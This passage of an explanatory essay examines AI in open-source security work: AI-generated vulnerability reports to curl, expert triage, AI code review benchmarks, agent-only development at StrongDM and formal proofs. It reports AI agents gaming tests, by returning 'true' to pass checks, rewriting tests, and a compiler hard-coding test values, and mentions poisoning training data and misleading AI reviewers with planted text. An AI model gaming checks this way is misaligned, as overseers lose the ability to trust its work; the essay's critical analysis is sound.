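Even at 15–16%, about five reports in six did not describe a vulnerability. In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl for the project and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In a post published around the time of his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that the security team spent several hours on them and agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and one was a bug that posed no security risk.

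A larger batch arrived on 5 November from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

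If curl's maintainers had followed the advice in the last finding, they would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability described in the report.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to something worth fixing, close to the 90.6% in Anthropic's May figures. The two samples differ in many ways, but the curl figures show that a high rate of real flaws may reveal little about the number of vulnerabilities. Stenberg's explanation is that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. He adds that human reporters also misjudge which bugs are vulnerabilities.

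The 11% is not a general success rate for AI tools. Experts and automated tools have searched curl for decades, so easy vulnerabilities are scarce, and the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what deserves even a low severity rating. They also can't ignore the reports. In October they brought forward a release to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first of high severity since 2023. Stenberg says that by that autumn, every vulnerability report the project received involved AI to some extent.

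### Why better reports take longer

A maintainer can dismiss an invented report by searching for the function it names. If the function and the defect are real, she has to work out whether an attacker could use the defect. The fix is usually quick, but Stenberg estimates that this assessment takes hours to days per issue.

His account of a typical report in May shows which steps take up the time. He verifies the claim, decides how important it is, writes a patch and finds out when the flaw entered the code, so that users can tell whether their version is affected. He then has to understand the flaw well enough to write a public advisory, and he discusses all of this with the person who reported it and the rest of the security team. By then curl was receiving more than one report a day.

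AI-written reports also slow him down because they often run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and several people using similar tools may submit the same flaw in different words. Reporters once found it difficult to produce a proof of concept, but now it takes them a prompt or two. This fits the argument for expert judgement, because machines now do much of the work of showing that a bug exists, and a larger share of the remaining work is deciding whether it matters.

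### Putting auditors in front of the maintainers

On 22 June 2026 OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced a programme in which outside experts do much of the work of reviewing and fixing security issues found by AI models. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every issue the models found before a maintainer saw it. They reproduced the evidence, compared the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. They also wrote patches, but maintainers decided which to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

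The engineers read only some of what the models produced. In one pipeline, agents studied old vulnerabilities, searched other code for similar mistakes and passed each candidate through two further checks for false positives. Only the strongest candidates reached an expert, who made the final decision on what to report but could not review anything the agents had wrongly thrown out.

In its first week the programme covered 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes, of which maintainers had already merged 37. The company concluded that finding bugs is "now the easy part", and that it is harder to confirm them, rate their severity correctly and write patches that maintainers will accept. Its engineers found that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance.

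By early November, the figures in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* had grown to 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases. The engineers had written 679 patches, and two-thirds of the issues still had no patch. Projects had accepted 472 of the patches. The other 207 were still open, so it is too early to know how many the maintainers will reject.

Maintainers who took part praised the results. One compared them with the other AI-generated reports the project receives, which are typically right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model". Another project received reports of nine new vulnerabilities in four days, despite an audit the year before and many AI scans by other people. But Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, and neither company's announcement gives the number of findings that engineers rejected, which would help show how much the human review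 added.

curl's own result was less impressive. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on the code and delivered 22 issues of varying severity. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports that the project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. Not all 22 need have been presented as vulnerabilities, and useful bug reports are no failure. Still, some false positives got past an experienced auditor, which suggests that skill in security doesn't fully replace knowledge of the project.

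Knowledge of the project can also make repairs much faster. The engineers privately reported eight problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections. Some involved login details that could go to the wrong website and size limits that took effect only after the program had stored an attacker's data. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

### Whether experts can write down what they know

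If maintainers' advantage is unrecorded knowledge, they could write it down for machines to apply. Trail of Bits has some evidence that this works. The security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives among the company's candidates. Results were most consistent when a project included a file listing the documents AI models should consult.

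The kernel project has adopted the same idea. Its instructions for AI assistants require them to read the threat model and use it to classify each bug before handing the result to a person. If the models do this well, maintainers will see fewer reports of the mounting kind, and the argument from unwritten knowledge will be somewhat weaker.

Documentation was not enough in the Mythos scan of curl. The model reported five vulnerabilities, but three of them were behaviour that the documentation already described. Documentation also can't anticipate every case. AI models now propose bizarre combinations of curl's many options that produce unexpected behaviour, and maintainers have to judge whether any real application would use them. To rate severity, maintainers often look back at how they treated similar flaws. Stenberg doesn't trust CVSS, the industry's standard scoring formula, and curl uses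 only four broad severity levels.

Past decisions are a useful guide only if they are reasonably consistent, and maintainers do change their minds. One Friday in April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug. curl has also, more deliberately, adopted a stricter standard for low-severity flaws. Stenberg has good reasons for this, since a formal advisory about a harmless flaw creates work for people around the world. But he also says that the team is overloaded and that he aims to turn down more claims. A maintainer in that position has an interest in deciding that a bug is not a vulnerability.

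The curl maintainers' judgement is subject to some checks. If they refuse to recognise a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal within the CVE program, which maintains the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and somebody else can list it. Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can challenge the maintainers' assessment. This gives attackers slightly earlier notice of these flaws, which Stenberg accepts because the team can't handle the volume of reports alone.

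Experts can also miss flaws in systems they know well. By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, many in code its maintainers had known for years. Stenberg concedes that human reviewers miss problems in new code too. He writes that they catch things AI misses, but that after people have run out of objections to a complicated change, AI reviewers commonly find another problem or two and are right more often than not. His argument that people should make the decision doesn't depend on their being the best at finding flaws.

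### Who answers for the decision

A second argument for expert judgement would hold even if machines judged as well as people. When a bad change reaches billions of devices, somebody has to explain it, repair it and deal with the people it harmed. curl's maintainers, Stenberg writes, "stand for every bit of code we merge – as humans". An AI model can't stand for code in any meaningful sense, because it has no reputation or contract to lose. Stenberg and some of his colleagues sell support for curl, so they are bound by obligations to customers as well as by pride.

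The kernel's maintainers have turned this principle into a rule. Every change to Linux carries a "Signed-off-by" line naming its submitter. By adding the line, the submitter certifies that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, another page of the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding the line. It requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

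The same page gives AI assistants a procedure for finding and fixing bugs. They must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix and test it. If they can't complete one of these steps, they must say so plainly, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. An assistant must never send anything itself.

The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The maintainers agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch and that contributors must disclose their use of AI tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written consensus, promised to draft the rules but did not commit to enforcing them.

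The rule would be hard to enforce in any case. A signature gives maintainers someone to ask when something goes wrong and gives the signer a reason to be careful, but it can't show that the signer read the code. Somebody who signs a hundred AI-written patches without looking at them breaks the rule, yet the patches look the same as if the signer had reviewed them carefully.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Under a separate article, organisations that use such systems must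 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties would not apply to most of the AI tools that find and patch vulnerabilities. The Act's high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. Scanning curl for bugs is not on the list, and even in a power grid, a component used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component under the Act's recitals. The rules on human sign-off for open-source security work therefore come mainly from the projects themselves.

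### Whether experts will stay familiar with the code

All of this assumes that the experts still know the system. Stenberg knows most of curl, though he doesn't claim to remember all of it, and he thinks that knowledge helps him make better decisions, find bugs and keep the design sound. If agents come to write most new code, maintainers may gradually lose that familiarity while their signatures look the same as before.

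Some evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

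An experiment with programmers is closer to code review. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 of them to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know, and gave an AI assistant to half, chosen at random. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. But participants who asked the assistant to explain things, rather than just letting it write the code, tended to do well. The experiment measured how people learn something new in a short session, so it can't show whether someone like Stenberg would forget what he already knows.

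curl's history gives a reason for doubting that he would. In May, the project's code contained lines by 573 different people, and Stenberg had become familiar with most of it anyway. Maintainers of large projects have always approved code that somebody else wrote. They learn it by reviewing it, debugging it and living with the consequences for years, and they could do the same with code from an AI system, as long as they keep doing that work and the code doesn't arrive faster than they can absorb it.

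The flood of reports had already begun to interfere with this. The maintainers of curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and the posts before it that they quickly returned to reviewing proposed features and working on parts of the code they had been neglecting. Investigating a vulnerability also teaches a maintainer something about the code, but only about the reported part.

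The risk may be greater for whoever maintains curl after Stenberg. He has no designated successor and doesn't want one, because he believes the project's documentation would let others carry on without him. That may be true of the code and the release process, but documentation alone seems less likely to pass on the judgement he uses to tell a bug from a vulnerability, which he acquired over decades of writing, breaking and repairing the same program.

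## The case for handing review to machines

Stenberg lets AI tools comment on changes to curl but leaves the decisions to people. Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, would let AI agents approve most changes by themselves. In *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), published in June, he argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review, that compulsory human review of AI-written code is a dead end, and that human review of routine changes is no longer worthwhile. He draws on existing studies and presents no new experiment.

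### Monperrus's argument

Code review became a formal practice after 1976, when Michael Fagan described how IBM inspected its code. Later studies at Microsoft and Google found that teams use it to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes to the code. Monperrus claims that agents can meet all of these goals at lower cost. He points out that people were never very good at finding defects through review. Researchers at Microsoft found that most review comments concern style, small improvements or questions about intent, and a 2015 paper from the company was titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*. A human reviewer usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the rest of the file, the tests and the history of every function involved, then write and test a fix.

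His evidence about security is thinner. He writes that AI scanners already outperform many manual reviewers, but the study he cites compared agents with professionals at penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission. Spotting a flaw in a proposed change is a different skill. He also relies on agents' high scores on SWE-bench, the benchmark whose tests passed many changes that METR's maintainers would have rejected. He offers no separate argument about team awareness, and he concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and might need mentoring or pair programming to replace them.

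Monperrus's second claim is that having a person approve code written by an agent, the arrangement most organisations try first, provides little assurance. A model can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error. The reviewer sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it because real scrutiny would take too long. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and reviewers have even less time for each change. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code instead and call in a person only when the agent's confidence is low or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

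This comparison is a little unfair to people, because the agent has a full set of tools and the human only reads a screen. A human reviewer can also run a fuzzer or ask an AI model for comments. But the tools don't give her more time, so the point about volume still holds.

The third claim is that human review is becoming less worth its cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and a change often waits more than a day for a response. As AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer flaws for a person to catch, but the person's time costs just as much. Monperrus thinks the cost of human review already exceeds its benefit for routine changes.

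He doesn't calculate where that point lies, but a hypothetical example shows what it depends on. Suppose 2% of changes contain a vulnerability, an AI reviewer catches 75% of those, and a human reviewer catches 40% of the rest. The human reviewer then stops one vulnerability for every 500 changes read. At $50 per review, that is $25,000 per vulnerability. This would be far too much to spend protecting an internal web page that lists the lunch menu, but a very good price for catching a vulnerability in the Linux kernel.

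Monperrus's exceptions fit this reasoning. He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. Much security-critical work falls into these categories, so even if he is right about most software, experts would still have to approve many of the changes that matter most for security.

Recognising which changes are high-risk can also be difficult. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a nine-line change to curl's code for a file-sharing protocol. The change created a vulnerability by leaving a request pointing to memory that the program would later free. A rule that sent only large or obviously sensitive changes to a person might well have let this one through.

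### A team that doesn't review its code

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can reach which of a company's systems, so a flaw in its product could be very useful to an intruder. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) set out two rules for the company's three-person AI team: humans must not write code, and humans must not review it. People specify what the software should do and which situations it has to handle. (The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM a month later, according to Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*.)

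The team began with ordinary tests, but its agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that returned "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. Agents could also rewrite any test stored alongside the code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish and are often stored outside the codebase. The software runs through the scenarios many times, and an AI model judges whether each run would have satisfied the user. McCarthy calls the share of satisfactory runs "satisfaction".

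To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working copies of the services its software connects to, including Slack and the login service Okta. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, describes the method in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. The agents built each copy from the service's public documentation, aiming for full compatibility with the software libraries that outside developers use to connect to the real service. Simulated employees then asked for access to various systems, as real employees would.

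This is a much better check than asking a model whether its own code is correct, because the software has to run and the agents that wrote it can't see all the scenarios. But satisfaction is a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only one failure. If a dismissed employee keeps access to the customer database in one run out of 10,000, and the software behaves properly in the rest, satisfaction is still 99.99%. StrongDM's *The Principles* includes adversarial use among the inputs to the process, so scenarios can cover attacks, but only those that a person or an agent thinks of.

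The hidden scenarios may also become a weaker test over time, because the agents keep working until the scenarios pass, and each failure they learn about reveals something about what the scenarios contain. McCarthy gives no figures for vulnerabilities in the finished software, so readers can't judge from his account how well the method protects against them. The method is also expensive. He suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, and Willison finds the approach far less interesting if it really costs that much.

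Open-source projects seem to have moved the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined agent-written changes that GitHub projects had accepted. In mid-2025 more than half received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. However, for 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had invoked the agent. Monperrus would probably call many of these reviews rubber stamps, and the data can't rule that out, because they record whether a review took place and not how careful it was.

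### How correlated errors weaken a second check

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's method is circular, because the same class of technology writes the code and judges whether it works. If the coding and judging systems share a blind spot, running more tests may never reveal it. How much this matters depends on how often both systems make the same mistakes.

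Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and only 1% of flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second reviewer contributes nothing and 10% get through. For cases in between, let *m* be the share that each reviewer misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

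*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of flaws get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

This can happen even when reviewers are unlike each other, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 90 easy flaws, of which each of two reviewers misses 2%, and 10 hard ones, of which each misses 82%. Each reviewer then misses 10% overall. Even if chance alone decides which flaws of each type they miss, both will miss about 6.8% of all flaws, nearly all of them hard ones.

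AI reviewers may share errors because they learned from similar data. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study of automatically generated tests in which the errors of AI-written checks clustered tightly, while human errors were widely spread. So a person could catch some flaws that a second machine would miss, even if the person finds fewer flaws overall than the first machine.

But the overlap between writing and reviewing is far from complete. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to write code for 50 security-sensitive tasks. They used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for inputs that would trigger a flaw. A typical flaw was in code that reserves four bytes of memory for each number in a list. If the list has 2^30 + 1 entries, the total is too large for a 32-bit number and wraps round to 4. The program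 then reserves only four bytes and tries to store more than a billion numbers in them.

Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of these provably vulnerable code samples back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable, with rates from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. Asking a model to look for vulnerabilities evidently draws on knowledge that it doesn't reliably use when it writes code.

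The 78.7% isn't a good estimate of how well AI review works in practice, though. Every piece of code in the test was vulnerable, so the figure doesn't account for false alarms. The code was also short and self-contained, and the models were old or cheap. The proofs of overflow assumed 32-bit arithmetic, so some of the flaws might be harmless on a 64-bit machine.

### What AI reviewers catch by themselves

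AI review was still close to useless for security in early 2025. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview version of Copilot's review feature on seven collections of code with hundreds of known vulnerabilities. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. One collection was WebGoat, a deliberately insecure web application that developers use for practice. Copilot reviewed 1,011 of its files and reported only a typing error.

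In a study from October 2026, Yang and colleagues collected 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. They confirmed most of the vulnerabilities by running the same test input on the code before the change, after it and after the repair. Each AI reviewer received the change, its description and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw. It got credit only if it explained the cause correctly.

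| AI reviewer | Vulnerabilities found | Estimated cost per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

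The differences among the top four are not statistically significant. At these prices, Monperrus's claim about cost looks strong. Claude Opus 5.5 found about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities at 44 cents and under 90 seconds per review.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. All eight reviewers of the nine-line change to curl commented on the right file, but four of them thought the program was failing to release memory, when the real danger was that it would keep using memory it had already released. A careful developer who followed up the wrong diagnosis might notice the real flaw, but might also fix only the reported problem. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a review that rejected a vulnerable change would count as a success, although fixing the issue it named would have left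 the vulnerability in place.

The reviewers were weakest on logic errors, finding about half of them, compared with nearly three-quarters of memory-safety flaws. Tools like AddressSanitizer can't make up for this, because they don't detect logic errors. The reviewers found about seven in ten vulnerabilities when the cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when it was spread across five or more.

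Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the reported problems were false alarms, but they did check where the correct finding appeared in each report. Grok listed it first in only about half of all cases (between 46.4% and 55.5%, since the order was sometimes unclear), so a developer who read only the first item would miss a large share of what Grok had found. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, but replacing it as judge with an older Claude model changed only seven of the verdicts on Opus 5.5's reviews.

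In *CyberDual* (2026), three AI reviewers caught 85–91% of 1,088 planted flaws. The flaws were all memory-safety errors in C or C++, and the study did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes.

### Whether different reviewers make different mistakes

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may approve a flawed change without showing doubt. His main remedy is to require that several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, all approve a change before it is accepted. Yang and colleagues' figures give some idea of how much this would help.

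An older model can miss almost everything that a newer model from the same company misses. GPT-6 Sol missed 63 of the 265 vulnerabilities. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 56% of the full set but only four of those 63, or 6%. If a team already uses the newer model, approval by the older one adds very little assurance. It would multiply the odds that a change is flawed by 0.94, compared with 0.44 if the two models' errors were independent.

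Models from other companies did much better. Grok, GLM and Claude Opus 5.5 together found 39 of the 63. The comparison is uneven because there were three of them and each was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it shows that mixing vendors can help a lot. Together, the top four models, all from different companies, missed only 24 vulnerabilities, while the best one alone missed 58.

The four models' errors were still far from independent. If they had been unrelated, about one vulnerability would have escaped all four models, not 24. Adding the other four models reduced that number only to 23. Most of those were logic errors, so a larger panel of similar reviewers would probably miss many of the same vulnerabilities.

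Part of the benefit could come from reviewing the code again, because the same model may notice different things on a second attempt. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The experiment was small and not specifically about security, and a matching program that nobody had checked by hand decided which errors counted as found.

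New instructions can also help a model find flaws it would otherwise miss. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 inside Anthropic's Defending Code, a set of tools and instructions for security review, it found 7.7 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities, including six that all eight models had missed in an ordinary review. But this review cost about ten times as much, and each report that identified one of those six contained more than a dozen findings. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, found 8.3 points fewer with OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

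A change of method may reduce the overlap more than a change of vendor. In Blain and Noiseux's study, the models failed to recognise 19 flaws that Z3 had found by arithmetic. Six conventional scanning tools, from several different makers, together flagged only two of the 90 flaws that Z3 had proved. The tools had different origins, but none of them did the calculation needed to detect these overflows. (Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the system that selected the flaws, so the comparison favours their approach.)

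Requiring every reviewer to agree has a drawback too, because it blocks more sound changes. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound changes and their errors are independent, together they will block 27% of them. Someone or something then has to decide which objections to ignore. If a person decides, much of the bottleneck comes back, and if another agent does, it may let a flaw through by overruling the one reviewer that was right.

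Relying on the same few AI reviewers creates a further danger. Two human reviewers at different companies are unlikely to share all their blind spots, but thousands of projects that rely on one model could all miss the same kind of flaw, and attackers would have good reason to look for it. Monperrus also acknowledges that a malicious contributor could add text to a change to mislead an AI reviewer, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

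### What a fair comparison would need

In Yang and colleagues' test, the best AI reviewers found about three-quarters of the flaws in 265 changes that projects had accepted. Whatever review the projects did at the time had failed to stop these flaws, so the results are good evidence that AI review would be a useful addition. They don't show that it is better than human review or could replace it, because the test contains none of the flaws that people caught.

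Suppose developers propose 1,000 vulnerable changes and human reviewers stop 700. An AI reviewer then finds 75% of the remaining 300, or 225. If it would also have caught 90% of the 700 that people stopped, its total would be 855, well above the human reviewers' 700. But if it would have caught only half of those 700, its total would be 575, and a project that replaced its human reviewers with the AI would become less secure. The AI reviewer's score on the 300 accepted changes would be 75% in both cases.

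To settle the matter, researchers would have to give AI reviewers and experts who know the project the same security-critical changes, before anyone had filtered out the flaws that people find easily. Some of the changes would have to be sound, so that neither side could do well by objecting to everything. Those who want to hand over review must show that machines find more of the vulnerabilities than the experts do, without blocking so many sound changes that people have to start reviewing again.

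## The case for machine-checked proofs

A flawed change can pass review because no human or AI reviewer noticed the flaw. A formal proof covers every possible input, including those no reviewer or tester thought of. Supporters of proof want AI systems to write each critical program together with a proof that it meets its specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and people would read only the specification.

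The physicist Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, calls this vericoding, as opposed to vibe coding, in which people ask for a program in plain English and may get one with bugs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal proof into ordinary software engineering. He thinks proofs suit language models because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. If the whole process becomes automatic, he writes, "we wouldn’t even need to bother looking at the AI-generated code any more", just as programmers don't look at the machine code their compilers produce.

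Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, makes the fullest argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He objects to testing mainly because a capable enough system can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without being correct. His example is a compiler written by Claude that contained hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. "A proof cannot be gamed", he writes, because it covers all inputs. He also worries that someone could corrupt a model's training data to make it write vulnerabilities subtle enough to pass code review, but a specification defines correct behaviour independently of the model.

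*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends the idea from programs to AI systems themselves. Its approach to safety guarantees requires a safety specification, a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification within that model. The UK's research agency ARIA funds related work. In the May thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Nora Ammann (2026) writes of AI-written programs that "our ability to verify whether that software is correct has not kept pace".

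Proofs apply most directly to patches and new code. They help less with vulnerability reports, where the hard part is often deciding whether a real bug matters.

### Proving that a copy stays inside its buffer

The function that copies a message into a 32-byte buffer shows what a proof involves. With both length checks in place, it looks like this:

```
if (length < 0 || length > 32) return ERROR;
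copy(buffer, message, length);
return OK;
```

A person might specify that, for every message and every value of `length`, the function writes only to positions 0 to 31 of the buffer.

The AI system's proof could split the possible lengths into two cases.

1. If the length is below 0 or above 32, the function returns before it reaches the copy, so it writes nothing.
2. Otherwise the length is between 0 and 32. The copy fills positions 0 to `length` − 1, and since the length is at most 32, the last position is at most 31.

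Every length falls into one of these cases, so the specification always holds. The checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and from a precise definition of what the programming language does, without running the function on any message.

If the AI system had submitted the earlier, faulty patch, it could not have proved the second case, because a length of −1 would have reached the copy. No valid proof exists for that patch, so the checker would have rejected any proof the system submitted.

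This depends on an accurate definition of the language. If the definition modelled the length as a natural number, which can't be negative, −1 wouldn't exist in the model and the faulty patch would have a valid proof.

### What a careless specification leaves out

The specification above guarantees less than it may seem to, since a function that always returns `ERROR` satisfies it, as does one that fills the buffer with zeros. Guarantees in real code can be similarly weak. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of using AI with Lean, includes a function that reads *n* bytes from a file. Its type guarantees that the result is exactly *n* bytes long, which stops later code from reading past the end, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the bytes are correct.

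To cover the content, the specification must also require that, whenever the length is between 0 and 32, the function returns `OK` and leaves `buffer[i]` equal to `message[i]` for every *i* from 0 to `length` − 1.

An attacker could still send 5 bytes and claim to have sent 32. The function would copy the 5 bytes and then 27 more from whatever lies next in memory, possibly somebody's password. If the program later sends the buffer back, the attacker can read it. Heartbleed, the OpenSSL vulnerability that de Moura says survived two years of code review, worked in much the same way. The specification therefore has to limit what the function reads as well as what it writes, and refer to the number of bytes that actually arrived.

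Old data can also leak. After a genuine 5-byte message, the other 27 bytes of the buffer may still hold part of the previous user's message. If that matters, the specification must require the function to clear those bytes.

None of these conditions covers timing. Suppose the message is a secret key, and a faster version of the copy clears the buffer and then skips every zero byte in the key. The buffer ends up correct, but the copy takes less time when the key contains more zeros, so an attacker who measures the time learns something about the key. A condition on the final contents of the buffer can't rule this out. The specification has to compare two runs. For any two messages *m* and *m′* of the same length, it must require

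trace(*m*) = trace(*m′*),

where the trace is the sequence of branches the program takes and memory addresses it uses. If the traces are always equal, an attacker who observes them learns nothing about the message except its length.

Specifications often begin with a condition on the input, such as "if the message is valid". The proof then guarantees nothing about invalid messages, which are the ones attackers tend to send. In the worst case, no input can meet the condition, as with "if the length is below 0 and above 32", and the specification is true of any function.

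### What seL4 cost to prove by hand

The best-known example of large-scale proof is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009. According to Kleppmann, proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle, or about half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for every line of code. ImperialViolet cites the project's retrospective, which found that the engineers spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and implementation.

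At that rate, proof by hand is impractical for most software. The 7% of Linux that OpenAI's agents selected for their search is about 2.8 million lines. Proving it would take more than 6,000 person-years, even assuming, generously, that the effort grows no faster than the code.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes the seL4 proof as showing that the kernel's entire C implementation matches its formal specification, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour (operations whose results the C language doesn't define, such as writing past the end of a buffer). The original proof assumed that the compiler, the kernel's assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. According to *PROMISE* (2026), the proofs now also cover the compiled binary, access control and the flow of information between programs. The proofs about the binary reduce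 the need to trust the compiler.

### How far AI has lowered the cost

Models have improved quickly at filling gaps in existing proofs. DafnyBench tests this with 782 programs in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver tries to prove programs correct using hints from the programmer. The benchmark removes the hints, and a model must restore them. In June 2024 the best model succeeded on 68% of the programs, and Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 89%, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). By June 2026 *AxDafny* (2026), a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached 92.7%.

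But the models start with a finished program and a correct specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a specification or build a proof within a real codebase.

Results were lower when models had to write both the program and the proof from a given specification. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* reported success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (which verifies Rust code), and 26.8% in Lean. The paper suggests that Verus was harder partly because its proofs must deal with machine-level details, such as numbers that grow too large for their type. Those details are a common source of vulnerabilities, so the Dafny figure probably understates the difficulty of security work.

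Newer systems may have closed much of the gap in Lean. In a May 2026 press release, the AI company Logical Intelligence (2026) said that its agent Aleph had scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, a test based on real software, compared with 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. The company also claimed 100% on another benchmark, Verina, and said that the benchmark's authors had confirmed the result.

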